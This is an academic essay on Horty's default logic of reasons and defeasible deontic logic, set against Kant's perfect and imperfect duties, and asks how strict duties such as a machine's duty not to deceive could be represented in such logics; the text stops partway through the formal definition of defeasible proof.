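# Default Logics of Reasons and Defeasible Deontic Logic as a Basis for Machine Duties

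## Duties, exceptions and conclusions that can be withdrawn

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition. In its standard form, once a reasoner has derived an obligation from some facts and rules, no further fact can remove it. Ordinary moral reasoning rarely works this way. Someone who has promised to come to dinner ought to come, but few people would still say so after learning that her son has just gone into hospital. Some newer logics allow such conclusions to be withdrawn. The American philosopher John Horty's default logic of reasons treats a moral consideration as a default, which is a rule that supports its conclusion when its premise holds, unless something defeats or excludes it. Defeasible deontic logic divides rules into strict ones, which no contrary rule can defeat once their premises are certain, and defeasible ones, which a contrary rule can defeat. A ranking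 determines which of two conflicting rules prevails.

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) seems a poor fit for such logics, because he held that some duties allow no exception to suit the agent's wants and denied that two duties could ever conflict. But his ethics also contains duties that leave considerable latitude, and he discussed hard cases more often than his reputation suggests. A logic that could represent all of this would have to handle both very strict and quite loose duties.

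### The universal law test

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) derives duties from a test on maxims. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on. It usually states an act and its purpose, and sometimes the circumstances, as in "when I am short of money I will borrow some and promise to repay it, knowing that I never will". The test allows an agent to act only on a maxim that she can at the same time will as a universal law. To apply it, she states her maxim, imagines a world in which everyone acts on it as a matter of course, and asks whether she can conceive of that world without contradiction and, if so, whether she can also will it.

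The false promise fails at the first question. If everyone in need of money made promises they didn't intend to keep, nobody would believe such promises or lend money on them. The borrower's maxim works only if lenders trust promises, and they would not if everyone acted on it. Hope (2022), in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, locates the contradiction slightly differently, following an interpretation from Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill. The borrower exempts himself from his promise but needs the lender to take it as genuine. On this reading, the argument does not depend on predicting what would happen to credit markets. The principle is at fault because it is supposed to apply to everyone but cannot include the lender he deceives.

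A maxim that fails the first question is contrary to a perfect duty. Kant describes such duties as strict and unrelenting, and says in a footnote that a perfect duty allows no exception in favour of inclination. This rules out exceptions for the agent's own convenience or desire, but leaves open whether there could be other kinds. Hope adds that an agent can always construe perfect duties negatively, as demands to refrain from something, so that one person can comply with all of them at once and towards everybody. This is easy to see with theft and false promising, but harder with two sincere promises that turn out to fall in the same hour.

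A maxim of never helping anyone passes the first question, since a world without mutual help is conceivable, but fails the second. On Hope's account, an agent with needs of her own could adopt this maxim only by special pleading, on the ground that her needs matter and other people's do not, and nobody else could adopt it on that ground. The maxim violates an imperfect duty, one that requires adopting an end (here the happiness of others) but leaves latitude in how and when to act for it. Hope imagines three people stranded on separate rocks in a rising tide and a rescuer with time to reach two. By saving two, the rescuer does exactly what morality requires and does not wrong the third. Hope and Thomas Hill disagree about whether the latitude also sometimes lets an agent decline to help simply because she has done enough. Readers of Kant dispute the distinction between perfect and imperfect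 duties, so it may not support pairing perfect duties with strict rules and imperfect duties with defeasible ones.

### Inference that new premises can undo

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity. A conclusion follows when it is true in every situation where all the premises are true. Extra premises can only rule out some of these situations, so the conclusion stays true in those that remain.

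Three sentences about promising are enough to show the difficulty:

1. Anyone who has promised to do something ought to do it.
2. Ann has promised to meet Ben for lunch at noon.
3. At noon Ann is the only person who can take an injured cyclist to hospital.

The first two premises imply that Ann ought to meet Ben at noon. Most people would give up that conclusion on learning the third, while still accepting that Ann promised and that promises bind. Classical logic does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from two premises still follows when a third is added.

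One could reply that the first sentence was false all along and should have listed its exceptions, but the list would be unmanageably long and would have to include cases that nobody has met or imagined yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* raises this problem for scientific laws that hold only other things being equal, and it applies to promises too. Even with such a list, if the rule reads "anyone who has promised ought to perform, unless there is an emergency, or the promise was extorted, or ...", a classical reasoner can conclude nothing about Ann without first proving that none of the exceptions holds. People take the promise to bind without that proof and change their minds if they learn of an exception.

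In nonmonotonic inference, a reasoner may have to withdraw a conclusion when premises are added. There are many ways to define it. Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, a proposal for machines that respect the authority of law, gives a simple definition. It starts with the known facts and a set of default rules, and considers every selection of those rules that is consistent with the facts and would become inconsistent with them if any other rule were added. A conclusion follows if each of these selections, together with the facts, entails it in classical logic.

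Suppose Ann has two rules. If she has promised to meet Ben, she ought to meet him. If an injured person depends on her at that hour, it is not the case that she ought to meet him. While the promise is the only known fact, both rules are consistent with it, and it follows that she ought to meet Ben. Once it is also known that the injured cyclist depends on her, the rules contradict each other, so there are two largest consistent selections, with one rule in each. One selection yields the obligation and the other yields its denial. Neither result follows from both selections, so the old conclusion is withdrawn. Nothing replaces it because the definition does not rank the rules by importance, which a usable logic of duty has to do.

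The pattern is much older than the formal work. Aristotle wrote of generalisations that hold only for the most part. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted that certain conditions can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the facts meet the standard definition of a contract. Formal systems appeared around 1980, when researchers in artificial intelligence needed programs that could draw everyday conclusions from incomplete information.

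### Standard deontic logic and the explosion

Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system in the field, adds an operator O to classical propositional logic. Op means "it is obligatory that p", and p is permissible when its negation is not obligatory. The usual semantics works with possible worlds. Some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the actual world happens in them, and Op is true when p holds in every acceptable world. Three principles of the system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* presents it, matter for what follows:

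- Axiom D: Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, then not-p is not.
- Aggregation: (Op ∧ Oq) → O(p ∧ q). Whoever ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
- Inheritance: if q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op.

Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations by stipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out, Op and O¬p alone do not contradict each other, since the contradictory of Op is ¬Op. Only a further principle such as D makes the pair inconsistent. In the semantics, D corresponds to the assumption that there is always at least one acceptable world.

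Kant would have accepted D, because he argued that duty expresses the practical necessity of an action and that two opposed rules cannot both be necessary at the same time. Wright agrees that enforceable laws ought to meet this standard but denies that they always do. Suppose one traffic law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. This situation is conceivable, but a logic with D rules out the conflicting duties it creates.

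Dropping D alone fails, because aggregation and inheritance do not depend on D, and together they turn a single conflict into an obligation to do anything. Let p be "the driver stops" and q be any statement, such as "the driver sets fire to the car".

1. Op. The driver ought to stop, by the first law.
2. O¬p. The driver ought not to stop, by the second.
3. O(p ∧ ¬p). From 1 and 2, by aggregation.
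4. (p ∧ ¬p) → q. A theorem of classical logic: anything follows from a contradiction.
5. O(p ∧ ¬p) → Oq. From 4, by inheritance.
6. Oq. From 3 and 5. The driver ought to set fire to the car.

Logicians call this deontic explosion. It happens because no possible world contains both stopping and not stopping. No world is therefore acceptable, so every statement holds trivially in "all" the acceptable worlds.

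Several repairs each block one step of the argument. A logician can stop it at line 3 by combining obligations only when they are jointly possible, or at line 5 by letting an obligation carry over to its consequences only when what is obligatory is also permissible. A third group of logics rejects line 4, but these logics also lose good inferences. Most of them, for example, can no longer derive that Smith ought to do alternative service from "Smith ought to fight or do alternative service" and "Smith ought not to fight". Goble's *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009) tested several such proposals against three criteria of adequacy, found that all of them fell short and proposed another.

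Wright's objection to the repairs is different and, in practice, more serious. Suppose one statute orders punishment for anyone who kills intentionally, a second forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed intentionally. In a weakened logic, we can derive that the court ought to punish and ought not to punish, without absurd consequences following. But the court still has no ruling. It needs a way to qualify one of the statutes or to rank them, and a logic that merely tolerates the conflict provides neither.

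### Outweighed, switched off, inapplicable, violated

Suppose Ann is not at the café at noon. Any one of four different things may have happened to her duty to meet Ben, and all four would look the same to him.

If Ann is driving the cyclist to hospital, another duty has outweighed her promise. The promise still counts, so she should ring Ben if she can and offer another day. The classic example is in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates says that one should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. The duty to protect people from harm takes priority, but the borrower still owes the weapon and can return it later. In defeasible reasoning, this is rebutting defeat, where a stronger rule supports an incompatible conclusion.

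Suppose instead that Ben rang at ten and released Ann from her promise. The promise is no longer a reason for her to go to the café, but the release gives her no reason to stay away, so she may still go if she likes. The philosopher John Pollock introduced the term undercutting for this kind of defeat, at first for beliefs. If a wall looks red and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose a reason to think it is red but gain no reason to think it is another colour. Horty calls this kind of defeat exclusion.

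If Ann never promised and said only that she might drop in, the rule about promises did not apply to her, and there was nothing to outweigh or disable. Whether a rule is inapplicable or disabled depends partly on how it is written. If the rule reads "anyone who has promised, and whom the other person has not released, ought to perform", then Ben's call at ten makes it inapplicable. Without the clause about release, the rule would have applied and the call would have disabled it.

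Finally, Ann may have promised, known that Ben was waiting, and stayed in bed because it was raining. She has then violated her duty, which stayed in force, since otherwise she would have done nothing wrong. She now owes Ben an apology. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises from the breach of another. A careless formalisation can easily confuse this case with the first, because in both a new fact brings a new obligation. *Cancelling and overshadowing* (van der Torre and Tan, 1995) therefore distinguishes an obligation that other obligations cancel from one that a violation only overshadows. If a logic treated the violation as one more exception, Ann's absence would cancel her duty to be there, and every breach would count as excused.

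### The question for a machine

A person who follows rules can usually tell these cases apart without a theory of them. A machine that acts on explicit rules can do so only if the rules and the logic encode the difference, so its designers have to choose a form for each duty. Suppose they give a household assistant a duty not to deceive. If the duty is a strict rule, it holds against every later rule and in every case, including Kant's case of the murderer at the door who asks where his intended victim is. If a second strict rule ever requires the deception, the two rules contradict each other. If the duty is defeasible, it causes no such contradiction, but any rule that ranks above it can permit a lie, even a rule that somebody added years later for an unrelated purpose. Such additions are to be expected. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), who work on how artificial agents can keep track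 of other people's norms, start from the observation that people often add exceptions or change their minds, so that norms come into conflict over time.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross called a duty prima facie if it holds only until a weightier consideration overrides it. Kant meant his perfect duties to be stricter than that. This raises the question of whether a logic designed for withdrawing conclusions can represent a strict duty as strict, or whether writing a duty into such a logic already makes it prima facie.

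## Default logic as a theory of reasons

In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published the first system of default logic, for reasoning with assumptions that stand unless there is evidence against them. A rule in his system has the form A : C / B. An agent who believes A, and whose beliefs are consistent with C, should believe B. Horty uses simpler rules in which C and B are the same statement, so that A supports B unless the agent's other beliefs rule B out. In his paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), he uses these rules to explain what reasons are and how they support actions or conclusions. He develops the account in a book with the same title (Horty 2012). On this account, Ann's promise is a reason for her to meet Ben because a default leads from having promised to doing what one promised.

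Many moral philosophers picture reasons as weights on a scale and say the agent should choose the heavier side. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, find this picture plausible for simple cases but inadequate for others. An agent needs to weigh two options only if they exclude each other, and may first have to work out whether they do. Some considerations also remove a reason from the scale without adding weight to the other side. A logic of reasons has to cover both kinds of case, but it need not settle which reasons there are, just as ordinary logic need not settle which propositions are true.

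### Facts, defaults and a ranking

Andersen and Rendsvig, in *Believing in Default Rules*, restate the definitions of the 2012 book compactly. A default theory with fixed priorities has three parts:

- W, a set of background facts, which the agent takes as certain
- D, a set of defaults, each with a premise and a conclusion
- <, a ranking of the defaults by strength

The ranking is transitive, and no default ranks above itself. It does not have to compare every pair.

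Suppose Ann is walking to the café when she sees a child drowning in a canal, with nobody else near. Nair and Horty use a similar example, in which the person in the canal is a friend. Let P stand for "Ann has promised to meet Ben", C for "a child is drowning and only Ann can help", M for "Ann meets Ben" and R for "Ann rescues the child". A double arrow marks a default.

- W contains P, C and ¬(M ∧ R), since she cannot do both.
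- D contains *promise*: P ⇒ M, and *rescue*: C ⇒ R.
- The ranking is *promise* < *rescue*.

The conclusions M and R describe what Ann does and contain no "ought". The promise gives her a reason to meet Ben but does not show that she will. The "ought" appears later, once the whole theory has been evaluated.

A scenario is any set of defaults from D. Here there are four: neither default, *promise* alone, *rescue* alone, and both. Each represents a possible view about which defaults Ann should act on, and the definitions below determine which scenarios are acceptable. A scenario's commitments are the facts in W together with the conclusions of the scenario's defaults.

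- A triggered default is one whose premise follows from the scenario's commitments.
- A conflicted default is one whose conclusion contradicts those commitments, in the sense that they entail its negation.
- A defeated default is one that some higher-ranked, triggered default opposes. The conclusion of the higher default, taken together with W, entails the negation of the lower one's conclusion.
- A binding default is one that is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

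A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. For Ann, the definitions give the following results.

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defaults | both | none | *promise* | *rescue* |
| *promise* | both | *rescue* | *promise* | none |
| *rescue* | both | *promise* | *promise* | *rescue* |
| both | both | both | *promise* | none |

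The facts alone trigger both defaults, so both are triggered in every scenario. In the second row, Ann is committed to M, and since she cannot do both things, ¬R follows and *rescue* is conflicted. *Promise* is defeated, because *rescue* ranks higher and R together with the facts entails ¬M. The scenario is unstable because it contains a default but no default in it is binding. Only the third row has the same entry in its first and last columns, so its scenario is the only stable one, and Ann should act on *rescue* alone.

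The clause on defeat has to mention W to handle Ann's case. *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, a set of lecture slides by Horty, uses a shorter clause in which the higher default's conclusion must contradict the lower one's by itself. This is enough for his standard example, where one default concludes that a bird flies and a stronger one concludes that it does not. But rescuing a child does not logically exclude having lunch with Ben; Ann cannot do both only because of where the canal is and what time it is. Under the shorter clause, *promise* would therefore not be defeated, the second row would be stable, and Ann could act on her lunch appointment despite the ranking.

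### Proper scenarios and extensions

Stability is the right test except when a default supports itself, such as "if Ben is at the café, then Ben is at the café". If this is the only default and there are no facts, the scenario that contains it is stable, because once the default is included, its conclusion supplies its premise and nothing opposes it. The agent would then believe that Ben is at the café without any evidence.

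Horty therefore adds a construction that starts from the facts. To test a scenario S, the construction begins with no defaults. It adds those that the facts alone trigger, then those that the facts and the conclusions so far trigger, and so on, always leaving out any default that is conflicted or defeated in S. S is proper if the result is exactly S. Ann's scenario is proper because the facts trigger *rescue* at the first step and later steps add nothing. The construction never adds the self-supporting default, so the scenario containing it fails the test.

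An extension consists of everything that follows logically from W and the conclusions of a proper scenario. Ann's theory has one extension, which contains R and ¬M. Horty proves that when D is finite, each of his extensions is also an extension in Reiter's logic for the same facts and defaults. If the ranking is empty, the two sets of extensions coincide. A ranking can therefore rule out some of the extensions that the unranked defaults allow, but it cannot add any.

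Some theories have no proper scenario at all. Suppose one default supports A outright and a higher-ranked default leads from A to ¬A. If the agent accepts the first default, she triggers the second, which defeats the first. If she accepts neither, the first is binding and she should have accepted it. Horty considers excluding such loops by restricting the form of the rules, generalising the definition of a proper scenario, or living with the loops. The last option needs some care, because if conclusions are defined as the statements in every extension, a theory with no extensions vacuously has every statement as a conclusion.

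### Two accounts of "ought"

Without the ranking in Ann's case, the scenario with *rescue* alone is still proper. The scenario with *promise* alone becomes proper too, because only defeat by a higher-ranked default had ruled it out. The theory then has two extensions, one containing M and ¬R and the other containing R and ¬M.

Saving a drowning child clearly outranks having lunch, but Nair and Horty describe cases in which neither reason seems to outrank the other. In one, a person has inadvertently promised each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same evening, and the twins would be equally disappointed. The two reasons are comparable and exactly equal. In another, Jean-Paul Sartre's student in the Second World War is torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. His reasons come from such different sources that it is hard to see how to compare them. A logic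 that required one reason in every pair to outrank the other would misdescribe both cases.

Horty defines "ought" in two ways, to match two views about moral conflict. On the credulous definition, an agent ought to do A if at least one extension contains A. On the sceptical definition, she ought to do A only if every extension contains A. With no ranking, the credulous definition implies that Ann ought to meet Ben and that she ought to rescue the child, though she cannot do both. The sceptical definition implies only that she ought to do one or the other, M ∨ R, because that is all the two extensions have in common on the matter.

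A credulous view would be absurd for beliefs. Suppose one default suggests that a man is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, another suggests that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and neither default has priority over the other. Nobody should believe both conclusions. It is less strange to think that a person can have two conflicting obligations.

The credulous account also avoids deontic explosion. Nair and Horty show that combining obligations only when they are jointly possible, one of the repairs already mentioned, does not prevent explosion by itself. It fails, for example, when you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to.

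1. You ought to meet Sam.
2. You ought not to meet Sam.
3. You ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal. From 1, since meeting him entails doing one or the other.
4. You ought to do one or the other and also not meet him. From 2 and 3, which are jointly possible.
5. You ought to throw Sam into a canal. From 4.

On the credulous account, the argument fails at line 4 because line 3 comes from the extension in which you meet Sam, line 2 comes from the extension in which you don't, and no single extension supports both. Reasons that don't conflict can still jointly support a conclusion. Smith's two obligations about military service hold in the same extension, so it follows that she ought to do alternative service. Horty gets this result without a rule for combining the reasons themselves.

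On the sceptical account, obligations always combine, and they never conflict as long as there is at least one extension and the facts are consistent. But the account may recognise too few obligations. Suppose someone has promised dinner to each of two twins but can dine with only one. On the sceptical account, she ought to dine with one or the other, and once she has done so, there is no unmet obligation for the other twin to complain about. On the credulous account, she fails in one obligation whatever she does, which makes better sense of the apology she will surely make.

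In *Reasons as Defaults*, a 2012 review of the book, Thomason reports that Horty finds both accounts tenable, even for judgements about what one ought to do all things considered. Thomason doubts that either suits an agent who has to plan. What several plans share is often not itself a plan, and the agent has to choose one of the plans by further reasoning.

Horty raises another difficulty for the sceptical account with a case about an inheritance. You want to put down a large deposit on a yacht, and you will lose it unless you inherit half a million dollars. Your mother and father each have that sum. Your brother says that your father is leaving his money to him and your mother is leaving hers to you. Your sister says that your mother is leaving her money to her and your father is leaving his to you. Both siblings are normally reliable. You inherit half a million in each extension, though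 from different parents, so on the sceptical account you should pay the deposit. But the siblings contradict each other, and both may well be wrong. Horty therefore questions the usual acceptance of such conclusions. The worry has less force for Ann's disjunctive obligation, because her two reasons rest on the facts that she promised and that the child is in the water, not on conflicting reports.

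### Rankings that are themselves conclusions

So far the ranking of defaults has been fixed in advance. In practice, people argue about which of two considerations matters more, and courts spend much of their time on such arguments. Horty therefore lets defaults support statements about the ranking, so an agent can conclude by default that one default outranks another.

Suppose a state law passed last year requires clinics to keep patient records for ten years, and an older national law forbids keeping them that long. Five defaults bear on what a clinic should do.

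- *State*: the state law requires the clinic to keep the records ⇒ the clinic keeps them.
- *National*: the national law forbids it ⇒ the clinic does not keep them.
- *Newer*: the state law is later ⇒ *national* < *state*.
- *Higher*: the national law comes from a higher authority ⇒ *state* < *national*.
- *Authority first*: both laws are in force ⇒ *newer* < *higher*.

The agent must now work out the ranking too, which looks circular because it needs the ranking to decide which conclusions to accept. Horty solves this by testing each scenario against the ranking it supports. For example, the conclusions of the scenario containing *national*, *higher* and *authority first* place *higher* above *newer* and *national* above *state*. Under that ranking, *higher* defeats *newer* and *national* defeats *state*, leaving exactly the three defaults in the scenario, so it passes. A scenario containing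 *newer*, *state* and *authority first* fails, because the ranking it supports places *higher* above *newer*. The clinic should therefore not keep the records.

This flexibility can weaken a duty that is meant to be strict. If a machine concludes only by default that its duty not to deceive ranks highest, another default about rankings can demote that duty, even if the new default doesn't refer to deception. To prevent this, designers have to put the relevant rankings among the facts in W.

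### Taking a default out of play

In all the cases so far, a stronger default defeats a weaker one by supporting something incompatible with it. For cases like Ben's call releasing Ann from her promise, Horty adds a predicate, Out, to the language. Out(*promise*) means that the default *promise* is out of play. He then changes the definition of triggering so that a scenario triggers a default only if the scenario's commitments entail the default's premise and do not entail that the default is out.

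Let B stand for "Ben has released Ann", and add a default, *release*: B ⇒ Out(*promise*). The facts are P and B, and there is no drowning child. If Ann accepted *promise* alone, she would also have to accept *release*, because the facts trigger it and nothing opposes it. But once she accepts *release*, *promise* is out, so it is no longer triggered. The only proper scenario therefore contains *release* alone. Its extension contains neither M nor ¬M, so on either account of "ought" Ann has no obligation to go and none to stay away.

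The definitions therefore distinguish a promise that is outweighed from one that no longer counts. For Horty, a reason is the premise of a triggered default. When *rescue* defeats *promise*, the facts still trigger *promise*, so Ann's having promised remains a reason and she has something to make up for. After *release* excludes *promise*, her having promised is no longer a reason, and she owes Ben nothing.

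An excluding default can itself be excluded. If Ann learns that the caller was a prankster imitating Ben's voice, a further default excludes *release*. Nothing then excludes *promise*, so she ought to meet Ben after all.

The idea comes from Pollock's work on undercutting and from practical philosophy, where Joseph Raz described exclusionary reasons, which are reasons to disregard other reasons. In his example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school would educate the boy well, but it is expensive, and Colin fears that choosing it would undermine public education. He has also promised his wife to consider only their son's interests in such decisions. Raz held that the promise determines which reasons Colin should consider and is not itself another reason for or against the school.

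Horty treats undercutting and Raz's exclusionary reasons with the same device. In a simplified version of Colin's problem, one default leads from the quality of the education to sending the boy, and a second leads from the harm to public education to not sending him. A third excludes any default that does not concern the boy's welfare. This removes the second default and leaves the first unopposed, so Colin should send his son. Pollock instead made undercutting a separate kind of defeat, and his theory handles some cases that Horty's does not. For example, if Eric says that he himself is unreliable, his statement supports a conclusion that excludes the statement itself, and no scenario is stable under Horty's definitions.

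In Horty's later examples, a default can be excluded while a weaker one remains in force. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The colonel's order excludes the major's, so the captain's order stands even though it ranks lowest. Several philosophers have instead treated exclusion as an extreme loss of strength, so that an excluded reason has a weight of zero, and Horty once developed a theory in which a default is excluded when its priority falls below a threshold. A threshold that excluded the major's order would also exclude the captain's, because the captain's ranks lower. This result is right in other cases. If three mathematicians of increasing reliability disagree, and the third says that the second is too unreliable to trust, then nobody should rely on the first either. Horty handles such cases by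 adding to the facts a rule that anything weaker than an excluded default is also excluded.

### Whether a weaker default can exclude a stronger one

A weaker default can never defeat a stronger one by supporting the opposite conclusion. But if a weaker default can exclude a stronger one, then giving a strict duty the highest rank does not make it secure.

Pollock held that an undercutting reason must be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts. He argued that if a belief is unjustified by some standard, it must also be unjustified by any higher standard. Horty rejects this, and mentions standards of legal evidence and the testimony of a jailhouse informant. Suppose a good witness says that the accused was at the scene, and an informant of doubtful character says that the witness is a habitual liar. Under a lax standard, the court hears both and the informant discredits the witness,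 but under a stricter standard the court excludes the informant and can conclude that the accused was at the scene. Thomason describes the same effect as a paradox about scepticism, in which someone who refuses to use weak defaults may believe things that a less cautious reasoner rejects.

Horty's definition of exclusion does not refer to strength, so a weak default can exclude a strong one. This is plausible for testimony, since the informant and the witness are talking about different things, but less plausible in an army, where a captain cannot exclude a colonel's order. For such cases, Horty tentatively suggests protecting a default by adding to its conclusion that it is not excluded. A protected duty not to deceive would have the conclusion "the assistant does not deceive, and this duty is not excluded".

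Horty gives only one proper scenario for such a case, in which the stronger default, a protected duty, wins. But under the definitions in the same slides, a second scenario is also stable, in which the weaker default excludes the duty. Once excluded, the duty is no longer triggered, and only triggered defaults can defeat others, so its built-in protection cannot defeat the weaker default. The remedy is to put the protection in a separate default that ranks above the weaker one and concludes that the duty is not excluded. This default stays triggered even when the duty is excluded, so it defeats the weaker default.

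Even this protection depends on rank, because a later default at the same level or above could still exclude or oppose the duty. The facts in W are the only parts of the theory that nothing can defeat, but a duty does not fit well among them. Suppose the designers add to W that if Ann has promised to meet Ben, she meets him. Every extension then contains M, and no default can remove it. But if Ann breaks her promise by staying in bed, the facts also include that she has promised and does not meet him. These three statements are inconsistent, so every statement follows from them.

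### Reasons that vary and rules that do not

Jonathan Dancy, a British moral philosopher, has argued that moral thought does not depend on principles. He starts from holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to her, but not if you discover that she stole it from the library. Dancy takes a moral principle to be a claim that some feature always counts in favour of an action or always counts against it. If holism is true, no feature does this, so no such principle is true. He concludes that a good moral judge relies on sensitivity to each case, a view called particularism.

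Horty can use exclusion to reply. His theory distinguishes reasons from principles. The default that leads from borrowing to returning is a general principle and always stays in D, but a fact about borrowing is a reason only in situations where that default is triggered. When the agent learns of the theft, they apply a second default that excludes the first, so having borrowed the book is no reason to return it to the thief. The theory is therefore holistic about reasons, as Dancy wants, but uses general principles to explain when a fact is a reason.

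The same approach covers considerations that support opposite conclusions in different circumstances. Suppose a drug makes red things look blue and blue things look red. An object's looking red is then evidence that it is blue. For anyone who has taken the drug, one default excludes the usual inference from looking red to being red, and another leads from looking red to being blue. A reason may also lose strength without disappearing. For example, Eric says that a distant animal is a bird, and Susan denies it. If you learn that Eric has poor eyesight, a default about rankings can place his testimony below hers.

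Horty's reply shows that holism does not entail particularism, but not that anyone could write down the defaults that morality requires. A particularist can accept the whole formal framework and still hold that each new situation may need an excluder nobody has thought of. Thomason describes Horty's own position as more moderate than Dancy's, and it is compatible with revising the defaults as new cases come up. The argument also shows how much a duty that is supposed to bind without exception depends on the excluders. Two agents may share every general duty and still act quite differently because they disagree about what excludes a duty from consideration.

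### Several reasons together, and the source of the ranking

Horty's ranking compares defaults one at a time. Nair and Horty illustrate a difficulty with this using the case of Max, who is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. He would not go just to see his aunt Olive or just to see his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see them both. If the default against going, based on the inconvenience, ranks above each of the two defaults in favour, it defeats them one after the other, and Max stays at home. Horty's later, more complicated definition of defeat lets several defaults act together, but it does not remove the difficulty, because each of them must still outrank the default they defeat.

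One could add a fourth default with both aunts in its premise and rank it above the inconvenience, so that Max goes. But the reason given by both aunts together presumably depends on the reasons each gives separately, and that dependence needs to be explained. Adding up strengths does not work in general. One symptom may be a reason to give a drug because it indicates a disease the drug cures, and a second symptom may indicate another such disease, but the two together may indicate a third disease, for which the drug is wrong. Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of how reasons combine.

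This weakness is partly useful for representing strict duties. A higher-ranked default defeats any number of lower-ranked ones, so small advantages to the agent can never add up to outweigh a promise that ranks above each of them. This is close to what Kant meant by refusing exceptions in favour of inclination. But the rule applies to the whole ranking. If keeping a trivial appointment ranks above helping one stranger a little, it also ranks above helping a thousand, unless someone has written a separate default for large numbers.

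Andersen and Rendsvig raise a different objection, using a smaller wedding to which only you and Petunia are invited. If she goes, you have a reason to go because you enjoy her company. If she doesn't, you have a reason to go because the couple would otherwise have no guests. You don't know what she has decided. It seems obvious that you should go, but Horty's definitions don't yield that conclusion. Neither default is triggered, because neither premise follows from what you know. Andersen and Rendsvig propose a logic in which an agent may treat an untriggered default as a provisional "if ... then" statement and reason by cases. This leads to some false beliefs. For example, someone who accepts by default that a struck match lights, and knows nothing more about matches, will also believe that a wet match lights when struck.

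The remaining difficulty is where the ranking comes from. Nair and Horty list several sources. A rule about penguins outranks a rule about birds because it is more specific, a meteorologist's forecast outranks a passer-by's because she is more reliable, and a colonel's order outranks a major's because he has more authority. None of these explains why rescuing a child outranks keeping a promise to have lunch. *Rescue* is no more specific than *promise*, and no authority issued either rule. Anyone who formalises the case has to supply the ranking herself or derive it from further defaults, which she then has to rank as well.

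Thomason asks the same question about the defaults themselves. A legislature can draft them, but an individual has to learn them, and he knew of no good theory of how she could. Suppose a learner has accepted that people ought to do what they promised, and then comes across a promise that nobody thinks binding. This may be an exception to her rule or evidence that the rule was wrong, and the logic gives her no way to decide between the two.

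## Defeasible deontic logic: strict rules, defeasible rules and priorities

Defeasible logic checks statements one at a time to see whether the rules prove them, whereas Horty's definitions test whole sets of defaults. The philosopher Donald Nute developed defeasible logic in the 1980s and 1990s. Nute's 1988 chapter on it, which came with a Prolog program, describes reasoning in which we assume that the case at hand is normal and withdraw our conclusions if it is not. *Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment*, a dissertation that extended Nute's logic to obligations, justified the extension by the "strong prima facie nature of moral reasoning". Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and colleagues later developed versions for legal rules, with separate operators for obligation and permission.

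### Five ingredients and two kinds of rule

Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, list five things that a theory in this logic can contain.

- Facts are statements that nobody disputes, such as "Ann agreed to meet Ben".
- Strict rules, written A → B, give an indisputable conclusion whenever their premises are indisputable.
- Defeasible rules, written A ⇒ B, give a conclusion unless contrary evidence defeats it.
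- Defeaters, written A ⇝ B, never establish B. They can only prevent the opposite conclusion.
- The superiority relation, written >, says which of two conflicting rules wins. It must not run in a circle.

The conclusion of a basic rule is always a literal, meaning a simple statement or its negation. Two rules conflict only if one concludes a statement and the other its exact negation, and ranking any other pair has no effect. Horty's clause on defeat also took the background facts into account, so meeting Ben conflicted with rescuing the child because Ann could not do both. In defeasible logic, the conflict arises only if somebody writes a rule with the conclusion that Ann does not meet Ben. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) adds such rules for an agent that can take only one action at a time, so that each action counts as not doing any of the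 others.

Such "counts as" rules are constitutive rules, which classify acts and situations, while regulative rules make acts obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Neufeld illustrates the difference with traffic law. One rule forbids proceeding at a red light, and another permits turning right at a red light if it is safe. A human driver sees at once that the second is an exception to the first, but a program also needs a constitutive rule that turning right counts as proceeding. It needs others to define safety, such as a rule that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. A subscript C marks constitutive rules and O marks rules that impose obligations, so "promised ⇒_O meet" means that whoever has promised ordinarily ought to meet.

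### What it takes to prove a conclusion

The logic tags each conclusion with Δ for definite proof or ∂ for defeasible proof. A plus sign means the theory proves the statement, and a minus sign means the theory can be shown not to prove it. Let ∼q be the opposite of q, F the facts and A(r) the premises of rule r. R[q] contains all rules for q, R_s[q] only the strict ones, and R_sd[q] the strict and defeasible ones. Antoniou and colleagues define the two positive tags as follows.

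```
+Δq  if  q ∈ F, or
         ∃r ∈ R_s[q] such that ∀a ∈ A(r): +Δa

+∂q  if  (1) +Δq, or
         (2) (2.1) ∃r ∈ R_sd[q] such that ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a, and
             (2.2) −Δ∼q, and
             (2.3) ∀s ∈ R[∼q], either
                   (2.3.1) ∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a, or
                   (2.3.2) ∃t ∈ R_sd[q] such that
                           ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a, and t > s
```

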